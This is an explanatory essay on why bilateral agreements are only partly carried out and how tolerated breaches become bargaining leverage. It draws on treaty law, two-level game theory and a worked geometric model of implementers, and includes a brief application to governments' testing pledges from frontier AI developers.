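# Why bilateral agreements go unimplemented and how compliance becomes a bargaining chip

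## Signing an agreement and carrying it out: the basic ideas

A bilateral agreement is an exchange of promises between two parties, which may be governments, companies or one of each. The parties often carry out only part of what they promised, and some then sign a new agreement on the same matter before carrying out the rest. Lawyers and political scientists have studied why this happens, why the side that is worse off so often tolerates it, and how an unkept promise becomes something to bargain with.

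Upland and Downland are two invented countries that share a river. Upland promises Downland that it will build a sewage works at a border town by 2020, and Downland agrees to pay a third of the cost. Upland's border province is responsible for building the works, but it had no part in the talks and has other uses for its money. By 2020 the works clean about half of the sewage. Downland's ministers know this but don't complain publicly because they want Upland's help with a railway. In 2022 the two governments sign another agreement, with much the same promise and a new date of 2027.

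Upland is the obligated party, the side that has promised to do something, and Downland is the entitled party, the side to which Upland owes it. These labels depend on the promise, so Downland is the obligated party for its share of the cost. The province is the implementer, the body that must do the work. In a company, the implementer might be an engineering team that never saw the pledge its executives signed. The half-working plant is an example of partial implementation, an outcome between the situation before the agreement and what the agreement promised.

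### From signature to result

A state that signs a treaty may still have to take a further step before it is bound. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the general rules for treaties between states, a signature is binding if the treaty says so or the negotiators intended it to be. Otherwise the state must also ratify the treaty by formally declaring its consent to the other parties. Between signing and ratifying, it need not yet carry out the treaty, but it must not do anything that would defeat its purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. Once the treaty is in force, each party must carry it out in good faith and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for not doing so.

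Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, distinguishes implementation, compliance and effectiveness, all of which come after signing. Simmons defines implementation as adopting the domestic rules meant to make compliance possible, and compliance as behaving as the agreement prescribes. Effectiveness is about whether the underlying problem improves. Upland could pass a clean-water law, finish the works on time, and still have a filthy river because an upstream factory not covered by the agreement keeps discharging waste. In ordinary speech, "implementing" also includes the physical work, and this wider sense is more useful for companies, which have no statutes to pass.

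The difference between signer and implementer hardly matters in law. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, adopted articles on what follows when a state breaks an obligation. Under the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001), a state is responsible for the conduct of all its organs, including provincial ones, even when they disobey instructions. Upland therefore cannot excuse a breach by blaming the province. The difference matters a good deal in practice, because a minister who signs in good faith may be unable to make the province build. Scholars still dispute whether breaches come mainly from this kind of incapacity or from incentives.

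### Falling short without leaving

Non-implementation is a form of breach in which a party keeps affirming the agreement but does what it promised late, only in part, or not at all. An omission can be as wrongful as an act, and a continuing breach lasts as long as the shortfall. An open violation is easier to recognise because the party does something the agreement plainly forbids or announces that it no longer considers itself bound.

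Suspension and withdrawal are lawful if a party follows the rules for them. Suspension releases the parties from performing for a time, but they must not obstruct a restart. Withdrawal ends the obligations of the party that leaves. A state can do either under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A government that simply lets a deadline pass gives no notice or reasons. As Simmons observes, such conduct is often deliberately ambiguous or slow, so it is hard to tell from honest delay.

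Signing a new agreement does not necessarily cancel unmet obligations under the old one. Under the United Nations convention, a later treaty between the same parties ends the earlier one if they intended the later treaty to govern the matter, or if the two cannot be applied together. Otherwise, the earlier treaty continues to apply where it is compatible with the later one. Downland's lawyers would want a line in the 2022 text about the missed 2020 date, because without one each side could later give its own account of what became of that obligation.

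### Types of agreement and their remedies

What the entitled party may do about a breach depends first on the kind of agreement it holds.

| Type | Legal character | Main responses to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Written agreement between states, binding under international law | Demand performance and reparation; take countermeasures; suspend or terminate if the breach is material |
| Memorandum of understanding | Often meant not to bind, though the title does not settle this | Protest, or withdraw cooperation; treaty remedies if the states did intend to bind themselves |
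| Commercial contract | Binding under national law | Sue, normally for money damages |
| Voluntary commitment | Public promise with no legal penalty written into it | Publicise the failure, withdraw benefits or, for a government, legislate |

Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, distinguishes a treaty from a non-binding understanding by whether the states show an intent to be bound. Guzman also offers a reason why governments so often choose the weaker form. When a builder breaks a contract, the customer receives the damages the builder pays, but when a state breaks a treaty, it loses some of its reputation and nobody gains what it lost. Both sides can foresee this when they draft, so they may prefer an agreement with no tribunal and little monitoring, accepting more breaches in return for a smaller joint loss from each. Guzman reasons that breaking even a non-binding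 promise must do a state some harm, because otherwise the promise could not affect its behaviour.

An entitled party can use these responses only if it knows about the breach. Verification means checking what the other side has done without relying on its word. Koremenos and Raustiala borrow two terms for it from the study of the US Congress in *Information & International Agreements* (2010). In a "police patrol", a central body inspects regularly, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. A "fire alarm" lets private parties raise a complaint, as investors can under many investment treaties. States also watch each other directly, with satellites or seismic sensors. Some agreements provide only for self-reporting, which is weak verification at best, since a state may misreport its own conduct.

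Two bodies of law apply to a known breach of a treaty. One of them, the law of treaties, governs whether the agreement continues. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a material breach of a bilateral treaty entitles the other party to terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if it is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. To terminate or suspend, the entitled party must invoke the breach, notify the other side, and normally wait three months for objections.

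The law of state responsibility governs what the obligated party owes. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) explains that this law covers any breach, however small. The obligated party must stop the breach and repair the harm, and it remains bound to perform throughout. The commentary adds that ending the treaty may be of little value to the injured state, whose main interest may lie in restoring the relationship; cancelling the sewage agreement, for example, would not give Downland cleaner water.

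If demands fail, the injured state may take countermeasures, temporarily suspending performance of an obligation it owes the state in breach. It must first call for compliance and, except in urgent cases, give notice and offer to negotiate. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. They may aim only to get the other state to stop the breach and make reparation, and must end once it has done so. The suspended obligation need not concern the same subject as the breach, although a related one is easier to justify. If there was in fact no breach, the state that suspended its obligation is itself in the wrong. Retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as ending voluntary aid, does not carry this risk.

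A dispute over dams on the Danube tested most of these rules. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of locks, but Hungary later abandoned its part of the works. Czechoslovakia asked it many times to resume. In May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated, and that October Czechoslovakia diverted the river into a substitute scheme on its own territory, taking 80 to 90 per cent of the water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found both states at fault. The diversion responded to a real breach, but it was disproportionate and so was not a lawful countermeasure. Hungary's termination was premature, and its own earlier breach had prejudiced its right to terminate. The Court held that the treaty was still in force because one party could not set it aside on the ground that both had failed to comply, which means two governments can remain bound for years by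 an agreement that neither is carrying out.

### How a complaint survives or lapses

An entitled party that does nothing about a breach does not immediately lose its claim. It can lose the claim by waiver, which means giving it up, or by acquiescence, which means leading the other side to reasonably expect that it won't pursue the matter. The International Law Commission sets a fairly high bar for both. A state may waive a claim by conduct, but the conduct must be unequivocal. When Nauru sued Australia over worked-out phosphate lands, the Court did not accept that Nauru had waived its claim by signing an agreement on the future of the phosphate industry. Negotiators had raised a waiver without agreeing on one, and the text did not mention it. In an older case, by contrast, Russia repeatedly asked Turkey for the capital of a loan and never mentioned interest. Turkey paid the capital, and a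 tribunal held that Russia had abandoned its claim to the interest.

Delay alone is not acquiescence, and an injured state can usually still bring a claim if it has notified the other state of it. One tribunal admitted a claim 31 years after the injury because the other government had received notice at the start. Nauru preserved its claims just by mentioning them in bilateral talks. Keeping a complaint in reserve therefore takes little effort. Downland could do it with a paragraph in a diplomatic note.

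A state can lose the right to terminate a treaty for breach without losing its claim for the harm the breach caused. It loses the right to terminate if, knowing the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty stays in force or accepts this through its conduct. If the 2022 agreement reaffirms the first one, Downland has probably given up the right to terminate over the missed deadline, but its claim for the harm may well survive.

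An outstanding claim over the other side's breach is also a poor excuse for breaking one's own promises later. In 1995 Greece undertook not to object to its northern neighbour's joining international organisations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". It objected to the country's entry into NATO in 2008 and, in court, alleged a series of earlier breaches by the other side. Greece defended the objection as a countermeasure, as a response to material breach, and under the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, a Roman-law defence that the blog International Law Observer describes as proof that the claimant did not perform its side of the bargain. According to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011), all three arguments required that the neighbour had committed breaches and that Greece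 had objected in response to them. Greece lost by fifteen votes to one. Simma (2011), a member of the Court, points out in the separate opinion *Application of Interim Accord* that the judges had found only one isolated breach. The law here remains unsettled. *Reactions to Non-Performance of Treaties in International Law* (2012) argues that the Roman defence still has an independent, if limited, role.

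### Compliance as a bargaining chip

Either side can bargain with compliance. In withheld performance, the obligated party holds back what it owes, or delivers it in instalments, to obtain something in return. Upland might indicate that the rest of the sewage works would go faster if Downland lent it money for a bridge. In a tolerated breach, the entitled party leaves a known shortfall unpunished, whether or not it keeps the right to complain, and the shortfall becomes a bargaining chip when that party raises it later. Downland might say nothing about the sewage until 2025 and then bring it up in tariff talks. Both tactics give leverage, the ability to obtain a concession because one can impose a burden on the other side or lift one. Both examples also involve linkage, which makes performance on one matter depend on what happens on another.

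The two sides have different legal positions. Upland already owes the works, and unless Downland has breached the agreement itself, Upland has no right to demand anything more for them. Downland has a claim that it may press, settle or waive, and it can presumably settle for a concession on tariffs if Upland agrees. Withheld performance is the harder tactic for outsiders to identify, because a plant left half finished when the province runs out of money looks just like one left half finished while a minister waits for a loan. Better evidence would be an explicit offer to finish in exchange for something, or sudden progress once the other side has met the demand.

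### Several companies and one government

Governments also obtain promises from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and sometimes from several at once, as in the White House accord of September 2026. The law of treaties was made for states, so it applies to these pledges only by analogy, but it suggests a way to analyse them. Lawyers describe some treaties with many parties as "bundles" of bilateral relations. For instance, nearly every state has a duty to protect foreign embassies, but it owes the protection of each embassy to the state that sent it. Suppose five companies each promise a government that it may test their models before release. This arrangement can be described fairly well as five bilateral relations, because the government can check, excuse or penalise each company separately, and one company's lapse does not prevent the other four from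 submitting to tests.

They describe it badly when each company's performance depends on that of the others. The International Law Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example of such interdependent duties. A material breach by one party changes the position of all the others, and any of them may then suspend the treaty for itself. A pacing agreement, in which frontier developers arrange to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, comes close to this type because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A conditional pledge, which is a promise to act only if others do the same, makes the dependence explicit. Even with separable promises such as testing, the other companies can watch how the government treats the first one to fall short and adjust what they expect for themselves.

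### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model can show that tolerating a breach is sensible under stated assumptions about what each side wants and knows, but not whether Downland's ministers fit those assumptions.

Statistical studies cover many agreements and can find which features go with better performance, but compliance is hard to count. Simmons points out that a "rate" of compliance lacks a clear denominator, because it is far from obvious what counts as an occasion for complying. Obedience to court rulings is easier to count, but governments that submit to a court are likely to be the ones already willing to make concessions. High compliance rates can also be misleading, because Koremenos and Raustiala note that states often negotiate "shallow" treaties, which are easy to keep because they more or less restate what the states already do.

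Experiments avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning people to conditions, for example with or without the power to punish a broken promise, so researchers can attribute a difference in behaviour to the condition. However, participants usually play for small sums and do not have to persuade a province or ministry to cooperate.

Case histories show the order of events and occasionally include a document in which one side offers to carry out the agreement in return for something else. But they overrepresent failure, because researchers study conspicuous failures more than agreements that both sides quietly kept. Researchers also have trouble finding out why an agreement wasn't carried out, since a government that is deliberately holding back has good reason to blame a provincial government.

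## A model of agreements both sides expect to be only partly carried out

In a formal model, the modeller stipulates what everyone wants and works out what they would do, so there is no need to guess at a government's motives. In *Patently Misleading*, Mertha and Pahre (2005) modelled negotiations in which both negotiators know, when they sign, that someone else will carry out only part of the agreement. They tested the model on intellectual property agreements between the United States and China. Their results differ considerably from earlier theories of how domestic approval affects negotiations, the best known of which is the political scientist Robert Putnam's.

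### Putnam's two-level game

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes national leaders as negotiating at two tables at once. At the international table (Level I), negotiators work out a tentative agreement. At the domestic table (Level II), each leader's constituents, who may be a parliament, ministries, interest groups or an army, decide whether to ratify it. A side's "win-set" contains every agreement that its constituents would approve in a simple vote for or against. Both countries must approve the same text, so an amendment by one side counts as a rejection unless the other side accepts it too.

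An agreement is possible only where the two win-sets overlap. A small win-set therefore makes failure more likely, but it can also help the negotiator who has it. During the Panama Canal talks, the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A negotiator with such a constraint can say that a concession is reasonable but would never pass at home.

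Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a party could keep its promise but decides it gains more by breaking it. In involuntary defection, a negotiator cannot deliver because ratification fails at home. For instance, Congress refused to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price after American negotiators had agreed to drop it in the Kennedy Round of trade talks. Putnam notes that a negotiator might present a voluntary defection as an involuntary one.

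Domestic divisions can also make governments more likely to carry out an agreement. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan to new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The three governments carried out virtually all of this. Putnam argues that they did so because each contained a faction that already wanted the policy but was too weak to get it through without foreign pressure. The negotiators also worried about what their counterparts could deliver, and President Carter said afterwards that each had been "careful not to promise more than he can deliver".

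Putnam defines ratification broadly enough to include implementation. If trade unions withhold the cooperation that an austerity programme needs, for example, ratification has failed even though nobody held a vote. But his analysis still treats the decision as a yes or a no, while implementers can usually comply in part, as a province does if it builds half a sewage works. Mertha and Pahre instead let the implementer choose how much of the agreement to carry out. Their negotiators, unlike Carter, knowingly promise more than anyone will deliver.

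### How the model works

The model has three players. U negotiates for the entitled party, B negotiates for the obligated party, and P is the implementer. In the river example, U is Downland (not Upland), B is Upland's government, and P is the border province. Each player has an ideal outcome, a point on a map of possible policies, and is worse off the further the actual outcome is from that point. Q is the status quo before the agreement.

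1. U and B agree on a text, which is a point A on the map.
2. P can stop anywhere on the straight line from Q to A. Stopping at Q means doing nothing, and going all the way to A means full performance.
3. P stops at M, the point on that line nearest to its own ideal.
4. U and B know all this in advance, so they compare texts by the M that each would produce.

The straight line is a strong assumption because it requires P to carry out the same share of every provision in the text. P cannot carry out the provisions it likes and ignore the rest, though a real province often could.

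### A worked example

The horizontal axis measures how much sewage Upland cleans, and the vertical axis measures how much of the construction work goes to local firms. The units are arbitrary. The status quo Q is (0,0). Downland wants a lot of cleaning and no favours for local firms, so U is at (14,0). Upland's government is at (6,2), and the province, which wants a smaller works and more local contracts, is at (4,3). The two governments sign A = (15,5).

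To find the share of A that P carries out, we multiply the matching coordinates of P and A, add the results, and divide by the squared length of A. This gives (4×15 + 3×5) / (15² + 5²) = 75/250, or 30 per cent, so M is (4.5, 1.5). The table gives each player's distance from its ideal, so smaller numbers are better. The last row shows an outcome that a second agreement could reach.

| Outcome | U | B | P |
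|---|---|---|---|
| Q, the status quo (0,0) | 14.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| A, carried out in full (15,5) | 5.1 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| M, what P does (4.5,1.5) | 9.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| After a second agreement (5.0,2.1) | 9.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

B would be worse off with A carried out in full than with no agreement, at a distance of 9.5 from its ideal point instead of 6.3. But all three players prefer M to Q, and B signs because it expects M.

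B's ideal happens to lie on the line from Q to A, 40 per cent of the way along. If B could give the province orders, it would raise performance from 30 to 40 per cent and stop there. So the province's reluctance accounts for only 10 of the 70 points by which Upland falls short. Upland's own government prefers to leave the other 60 undone. In Putnam's terms the breach is partly involuntary but mostly voluntary, although Upland's ministers could truthfully tell Downland that the province is doing less than they would like.

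P also does better as implementer than it would with only a vote. If it could only approve or reject, the province would accept any point on the line that it prefers to Q, which means anything up to 60 per cent of A. As implementer it stops at 30 per cent. When the text is long enough, P always stops half as far along the line as it would accept in a vote, because the nearest point to P lies midway between Q and the furthest point P would tolerate. If the province could only vote, the two governments could have agreed on (7,1.5), which both prefer to M and which the province would have approved. They could not have agreed on (15,5), because both B and P would have rejected it.

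### Why the partial outcomes lie on a circle

M is the point on the line nearest to P, so the line from P to M meets the line from Q to A at a right angle. Every point where lines from Q and P meet at a right angle lies on the circle with diameter QP. So whatever text the negotiators choose, a partial outcome must lie on that circle. Here the circle has centre (2, 1.5) and radius 2.5, and M is its rightmost point.

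P carries out a text inside the circle in full, because the text comes before the point on the line nearest to P. P carries out a text outside the circle only up to the circle's edge, and does nothing if the text leads away from what P wants. One agreement can therefore produce any outcome inside or on the circle, but none outside it.

No fully implementable deal is better than M for both negotiators. Such a deal would have to lie in the disc, and every other point of the disc is to the left of M, while U and B are both outside the circle, to the right of M. Moving straight left therefore takes the outcome away from both. U is slightly below M and B is slightly above, so moving left and up takes the outcome away from U, and moving left and down takes it away from B.

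A fully implementable deal can equal M, though. If the two governments wrote (4.5,1.5) into the text, the province would carry out all of it. The texts (4.5,1.5), (15,5) and (30,10) lie in the same direction from Q and lead to the same sewage works. Once a text is far enough from Q, only its direction affects the outcome, and even the direction leaves little to bargain over. Between the point on the circle that U likes best and the one that B likes best, U's distance varies only from about 9.6 to 9.7 and B's from about 1.5 to 1.7.

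### Seven hypotheses

Seven hypotheses follow from the model's assumptions. The numbers are only for reference.

H1. Negotiators sign agreements they expect the implementer to carry out only in part. They care about M, so the gap between M and A is no reason to refuse to sign.

H2. A negotiator may sign a text that it would reject if full performance were certain. On the line in the example, B would accept full performance of anything up to (12,4), and A goes beyond that. Under Putnam's rules, B's side would have voted down such a text.

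H3. Partial implementation still leaves both negotiators (U and B) and the implementer (P) better off than before. P can stay at Q, so it moves only if it gains, and U and B can decline to sign.

Under H4, how much of an agreement is carried out depends on what the implementer wants, and a more ambitious text does not raise it. If the province's ideal were (8,6) instead of (4,3), it would carry out 60 per cent of the same text.

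No text that the implementer would carry out in full could make both negotiators better off if they have picked a point on the circle's rim that suits them both as well as possible. This follows from the circle.

H6. Neither negotiator punishes the shortfall. B doesn't want A carried out in full. U wants more, but it learned nothing new when the province stopped at M, and its obvious sanction, terminating the agreement, would hurt it. If Downland did this and the works closed, its distance would go back from 9.6 to 14. A believable threat to terminate would help Downland a lot, because the province would carry out as much as 60 per cent of A to avoid losing the agreement. The threat would in effect turn the province's choice back into a yes-or-no vote. But the province knows that once it has stopped at 30 per cent, Downland is better off keeping what it has.

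H7. The parties sign a series of agreements on the same matter, each adding less than the one before. After the first agreement, M becomes the new status quo, and the same reasoning applies again with a smaller circle whose diameter runs from M to P. For example, a second text at (9.5,7.5) would bring the outcome to about (5.0,2.1). All three players would gain again, but the step would be about 0.8 units long, compared with 4.7 for the first. A third step would be roughly 0.3. If the players' wishes never change, the outcomes approach a point near (5.2,2.4), between B's ideal and P's, where no further move would benefit both B and P. Downland gets about nine tenths of its total gain from the first agreement.

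To get the province to do more, the second agreement has to point in a new direction. M is already the province's favourite point on the line to A, so repeating A would not move it any further. In the example, the second agreement makes progress by offering more local contracts. On this model, Upland and Downland's 2022 agreement would produce no more building, because it makes much the same promise with a later date. If building did speed up after such an agreement, the likely cause would be a change in what the province wanted or in who was doing the work.

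### What fails without complete information

The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's wishes. Putnam assumes the opposite, at least implicitly, since negotiators who knew both win-sets for certain would never submit an agreement that was going to fail. Mertha and Pahre can therefore explain a shortfall that surprises no one, which is useful for agreements that repeatedly go wrong in the same way. But their model cannot account for a government that is honestly mistaken about its own province's wishes.

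Uncertainty makes a strong text risky for B. Suppose there is some chance that a zealous new governor will carry out A in full. If B wants to minimize its expected distance from its ideal, it will still prefer signing A to signing nothing as long as it puts that chance below 60 per cent. But the modest text (4.5,1.5) offers the same gain without the risk, so B should now insist on it. U should insist on A, since U would welcome the zealous governor. With complete information the choice between the two texts made no difference to the outcome, but now B and U have reason to disagree over it, and H1 and H2 become much less secure.

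H6 weakens too. If Downland did not know what the province wanted, it could reasonably treat a poor result as bad faith, and might punish it to discourage more of the same. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study trade agreements in which governments cannot predict how hard domestic firms will press for protection. Sometimes the pressure forces a government to break a promise it would rather keep, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Their solution is an escape clause that lets a government temporarily suspend its concessions if it accepts a penalty, and then return to the agreement without retaliation. Governments use the clause constantly if the penalty is too small, but a government under severe pressure leaves the agreement altogether if the penalty is too large.

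In this model, the other side tolerates the lapse because it may need the same clause later. The lapse is also temporary and compensated, whereas the shortfall at M is permanent and without compensation. An entitled party that tolerates noncompliance may be in either situation, and a useful clue is whether the obligated party has given anything in return.

### More than one implementer, and duties on both sides

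A large promise usually needs several bodies to carry it out. Suppose a second province, with its ideal at (10,0), shares the work. Alone, it would carry out 60 per cent of A. If each province controls half of the project, the result is the average, 45 per cent. If either can halt the whole project, the more reluctant one decides and the figure stays at 30 per cent. The single circle no longer reliably predicts the outcome, which now depends on how the work is divided as well as on what the provinces want. H4 holds only in a looser form, and an entitled party that deals with one cooperative ministry can easily misjudge how much of the whole promise will be carried out.

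Other actors may also be able to overrule the implementer. Dimitrova and Steunenberg (2016), in *The power of implementers*, model how member states carry out EU directives, and apply the model to rules on movable cultural goods such as paintings. Domestic policy-makers write the directive into national law, an administrative body decides what happens in practice, and then the policy-makers and the European Commission review the result. The policy-makers can pass more detailed legislation or replace the head of the agency. The Commission can start infringement proceedings, but enforcement takes resources, so it lets smaller deviations pass.

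The implementer in this model can depart from the law only as far as its overseers will tolerate. It has more room if the domestic policy-makers disagree, because they cannot agree on a correction, and more still if the Commission sees only the text of the national law and not what officials do. Dimitrova and Steunenberg find that precise implementation occurs only when the implementer likes the European policy and the domestic policy-makers could not agree to move away from it. Oversight therefore limits the shortfall but does not remove it. In the river example, oversight by Upland's own government would add at most 10 points, because that government wants only 40 per cent of A.

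Mertha and Pahre also give duties to only one side, which is why the entitled party in their model has so little to hold back. Downland, however, has promised a third of the cost. It could pay in stages as construction progressed, and withholding a payment would save it money, whereas terminating the agreement would harm it. H6 then fails, or at least needs a further reason for Downland to keep paying. Two-sided duties also make the outcome harder to predict, because Downland's treasury may be reluctant to carry out its part too.

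Two sides that exchange commitments do not always end up withholding them from each other. At Bonn, the Germans and the Japanese irrevocably enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, although the accord had no provisions on sequence to protect them. Putnam remarks that the temptation to renege should by then have been overpowering, yet hardly anyone in the administration, on either side of the argument, treated the promise as irrelevant, because breaking it would have done serious political and diplomatic damage. Bonn was an unusually successful summit, so it shows that such restraint is possible but is weak evidence of how common it is.

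### What fails when the players look ahead

Under H7, we assume that the players choose each agreement for its immediate effect. Negotiators who thought one agreement ahead could do better by first signing a text about cleaning alone, (15,0), which the province would carry out as far as (4,0). That outcome is worse than M for both negotiators, but a second text at (9,5) would then bring them to (5.5,1.5). U's distance would be 8.6 and B's 0.7, compared with 9.2 and 1.0 after two agreements in the short-sighted series. Taking up the issues in a different order lets them get past part of the province's resistance.

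The province ends up further from its ideal this way, at 2.1 instead of 1.3. A province that also looked ahead might therefore stop short of (4,0) in the first round, so that the second text would not move it as far. The rule that P goes to the nearest point would then no longer hold, and the circle would no longer apply. An implementer that expects another round of talks could have good reason to drag its feet, even if doing so looks pointless in the short run.

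Looking ahead can also prevent agreement. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, analyse bargaining in which the players' preferences change over time and each agreement becomes the next status quo. Anyone who accepts a deal today also accepts it as the starting point for tomorrow, when they may want something else. The players therefore disagree more often than they would if the status quo were fixed from outside. Under some conditions, sufficiently patient players never agree, even if their preferences are almost identical. The steady run of small improvements in H7 therefore depends on players being fairly impatient or having stable preferences. Ministers who expect to leave office soon may well be impatient enough.

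### Why sign a strong text at all?

To explain overpromising, Mertha and Pahre have to assume that negotiators prefer a strong text poorly kept to a weak text fully kept. The model's geometry alone is not enough, because the texts (4.5,1.5) and (15,5) produce the same works, and negotiators who cared only about results would have no reason to choose the second. Without the assumption, the governments could just as well write down what the province is going to do. The river would be just as dirty, but the model would no longer support H1 and H2, and there might be no breach to punish.

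Elections give governments one reason to prefer a treaty that may not be kept. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models a government that negotiates an environmental treaty and then faces the voters. The treaty sets a sanction for non-compliance, and whichever party wins the election decides whether to comply or accept the sanction. If the sanction is high enough to make both the "green" and the "brown" party comply, the treaty gives voters no reason to choose between them. An incumbent can therefore gain by negotiating a weaker treaty that only the green party would honour. A green incumbent sets the sanction high enough for the median voter to want compliance, while a brown one sets it low enough for the median voter to prefer the sanction. Incumbents from either party also promise too much, to make up for the chance that the treaty will not be kept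 in full.

This supports the assumption only in part. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, whether a treaty is kept depends on who wins the next election, whereas everyone in Mertha and Pahre's model knows that P will stop at 30 per cent. Voters who knew that would presumably give a minister little credit for the other 70 per cent. The preference for a strong text makes more sense if the public reads the announcement and never hears about the works, or if Downland expects to use the unkept part as a claim in later talks.

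Under the model's assumption, a compliance rate can be a poor measure of what an agreement achieved. An auditor who compared the works with the text would report 30 per cent compliance with (15,5) and full compliance with (4.5,1.5), even though the works were the same in both cases.

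## Models of why breaches are tolerated and how compliance becomes leverage

In Mertha and Pahre's model, the entitled party doesn't punish a shortfall because it expected the shortfall and would be worse off if it ended the agreement. Real governments usually know less than the party in the model. When Downland's ministers learn that the works clean only half of the sewage, they have to guess whether the province could do more and whether a penalty would make it do so. Scholars disagree about which guess is usually right.

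### Incapacity or incentives

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments seldom make a calculated decision to break a treaty. They assume that states have a general tendency to comply, but admit that nobody can test this. No one knows, for example, how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They still think the assumption is plausible, partly because officials have too little time to reconsider every obligation and so tend to follow the existing rule.

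They trace most shortfalls to ambiguity, limited capacity and time lags. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, banned import quotas, but the ban was ambiguous. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily", and lawyers could argue either way about whether this was a breach. Capacity was the problem under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after its signing, only about half of the members had fully reported their consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise. Time lags mattered under the START treaty, which gave the United States and the Soviet Union seven years to cut their nuclear arsenals, so a count in the second year would have been weak evidence of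 whether either side meant to comply.

On this view, the entitled party should clarify the text, offer technical help, and keep asking for explanations. Each failed explanation removes an excuse, until the obligated party must either comply or defy the rule openly. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to a motorway speed limit. Police let most drivers go about ten miles an hour over it and try to keep speeding within bounds. Governments likewise accept some non-compliance, and press harder when they think the whole arrangement is close to collapse.

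Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high and enforcement rare, but argue that governments choose what they sign, so a good record may only show that they promised little. They compare this to a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals. Its concerts have about as many wrong notes as those in a rival district that made no cuts, but its orchestras may have switched to easier music. They therefore focus on an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For example, the SALT II arms treaty let each side increase its missiles with multiple warheads by 40 per cent, which fitted what both were planning anyway.

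In their model, deeper agreements need more enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as tariff cuts deepen. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain from cutting them, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. Each country values a benefit in the next period at 95 per cent of the same benefit now (a discount factor of 0.95). A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if each side would answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. The deepest treaty that can hold cuts them by about 37 per cent, and it needs the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs.

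Both camps cite the case of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oily water tankers could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored it. New rules in 1978 required separate ballast tanks, and compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes credit a standard that port officials could easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that officials could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because the new rules made checks easier and penalties heavier at the same time, the case cannot show which change raised compliance.

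The first camp's best reply is that shallow agreements can become deep ones. The 1985 ozone convention required little more than cooperation on research, the 1987 protocol required a 50 per cent cut in consumption by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to a complete phase-out. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the 1987 cuts were mostly ones polluters were ready to make anyway. That objection is good against the 1987 target but probably weaker against the phase-out.

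Their best evidence is a set of breaches with no innocent explanation. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, an Italian and a Japanese cruiser were each 20 per cent heavier than announced, which is hard to blame on vague wording or a shortage of engineers. Still, they concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They also have trouble explaining the deep arms cuts around the end of the Cold War, which had little enforcement behind them. Their only reply is that the Soviet system was changing so much that nobody can say what it would have done otherwise.

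One camp is persuasive about promises that a government may be unable to keep, and the other about promises that it can keep if it chooses. Many governments need help to count their chemical imports, for example, but any government can stop building a ship at the agreed weight. Downland's ministers need to know which kind of promise they are dealing with, because a penalty will not supply the engineers the province lacks.

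### A long shared future

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, adds a negotiation stage before enforcement. Two states first hold out for different deals until one gives way. They then carry out the agreed deal, and each is tempted to cheat.

A deal z gives state 1 a benefit of z a year and state 2 a benefit of 1 − z. State 1 prefers deal x and state 2 prefers deal y, where x is larger than y. A cheat gains a a year until the other side notices, which takes a time Δ (delta). After that cooperation ends for good, and the two states lose c₁ and c₂ a year. The discount rate r measures impatience, so a low r means that both sides care a lot about the future. State 1 will keep to the deal if

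rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c₁) / (a − z)],

and the condition for state 2 is the same with c₂ for c₁ and 1 − z for z. If neither state gives way at once, the expected wait for an agreement is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

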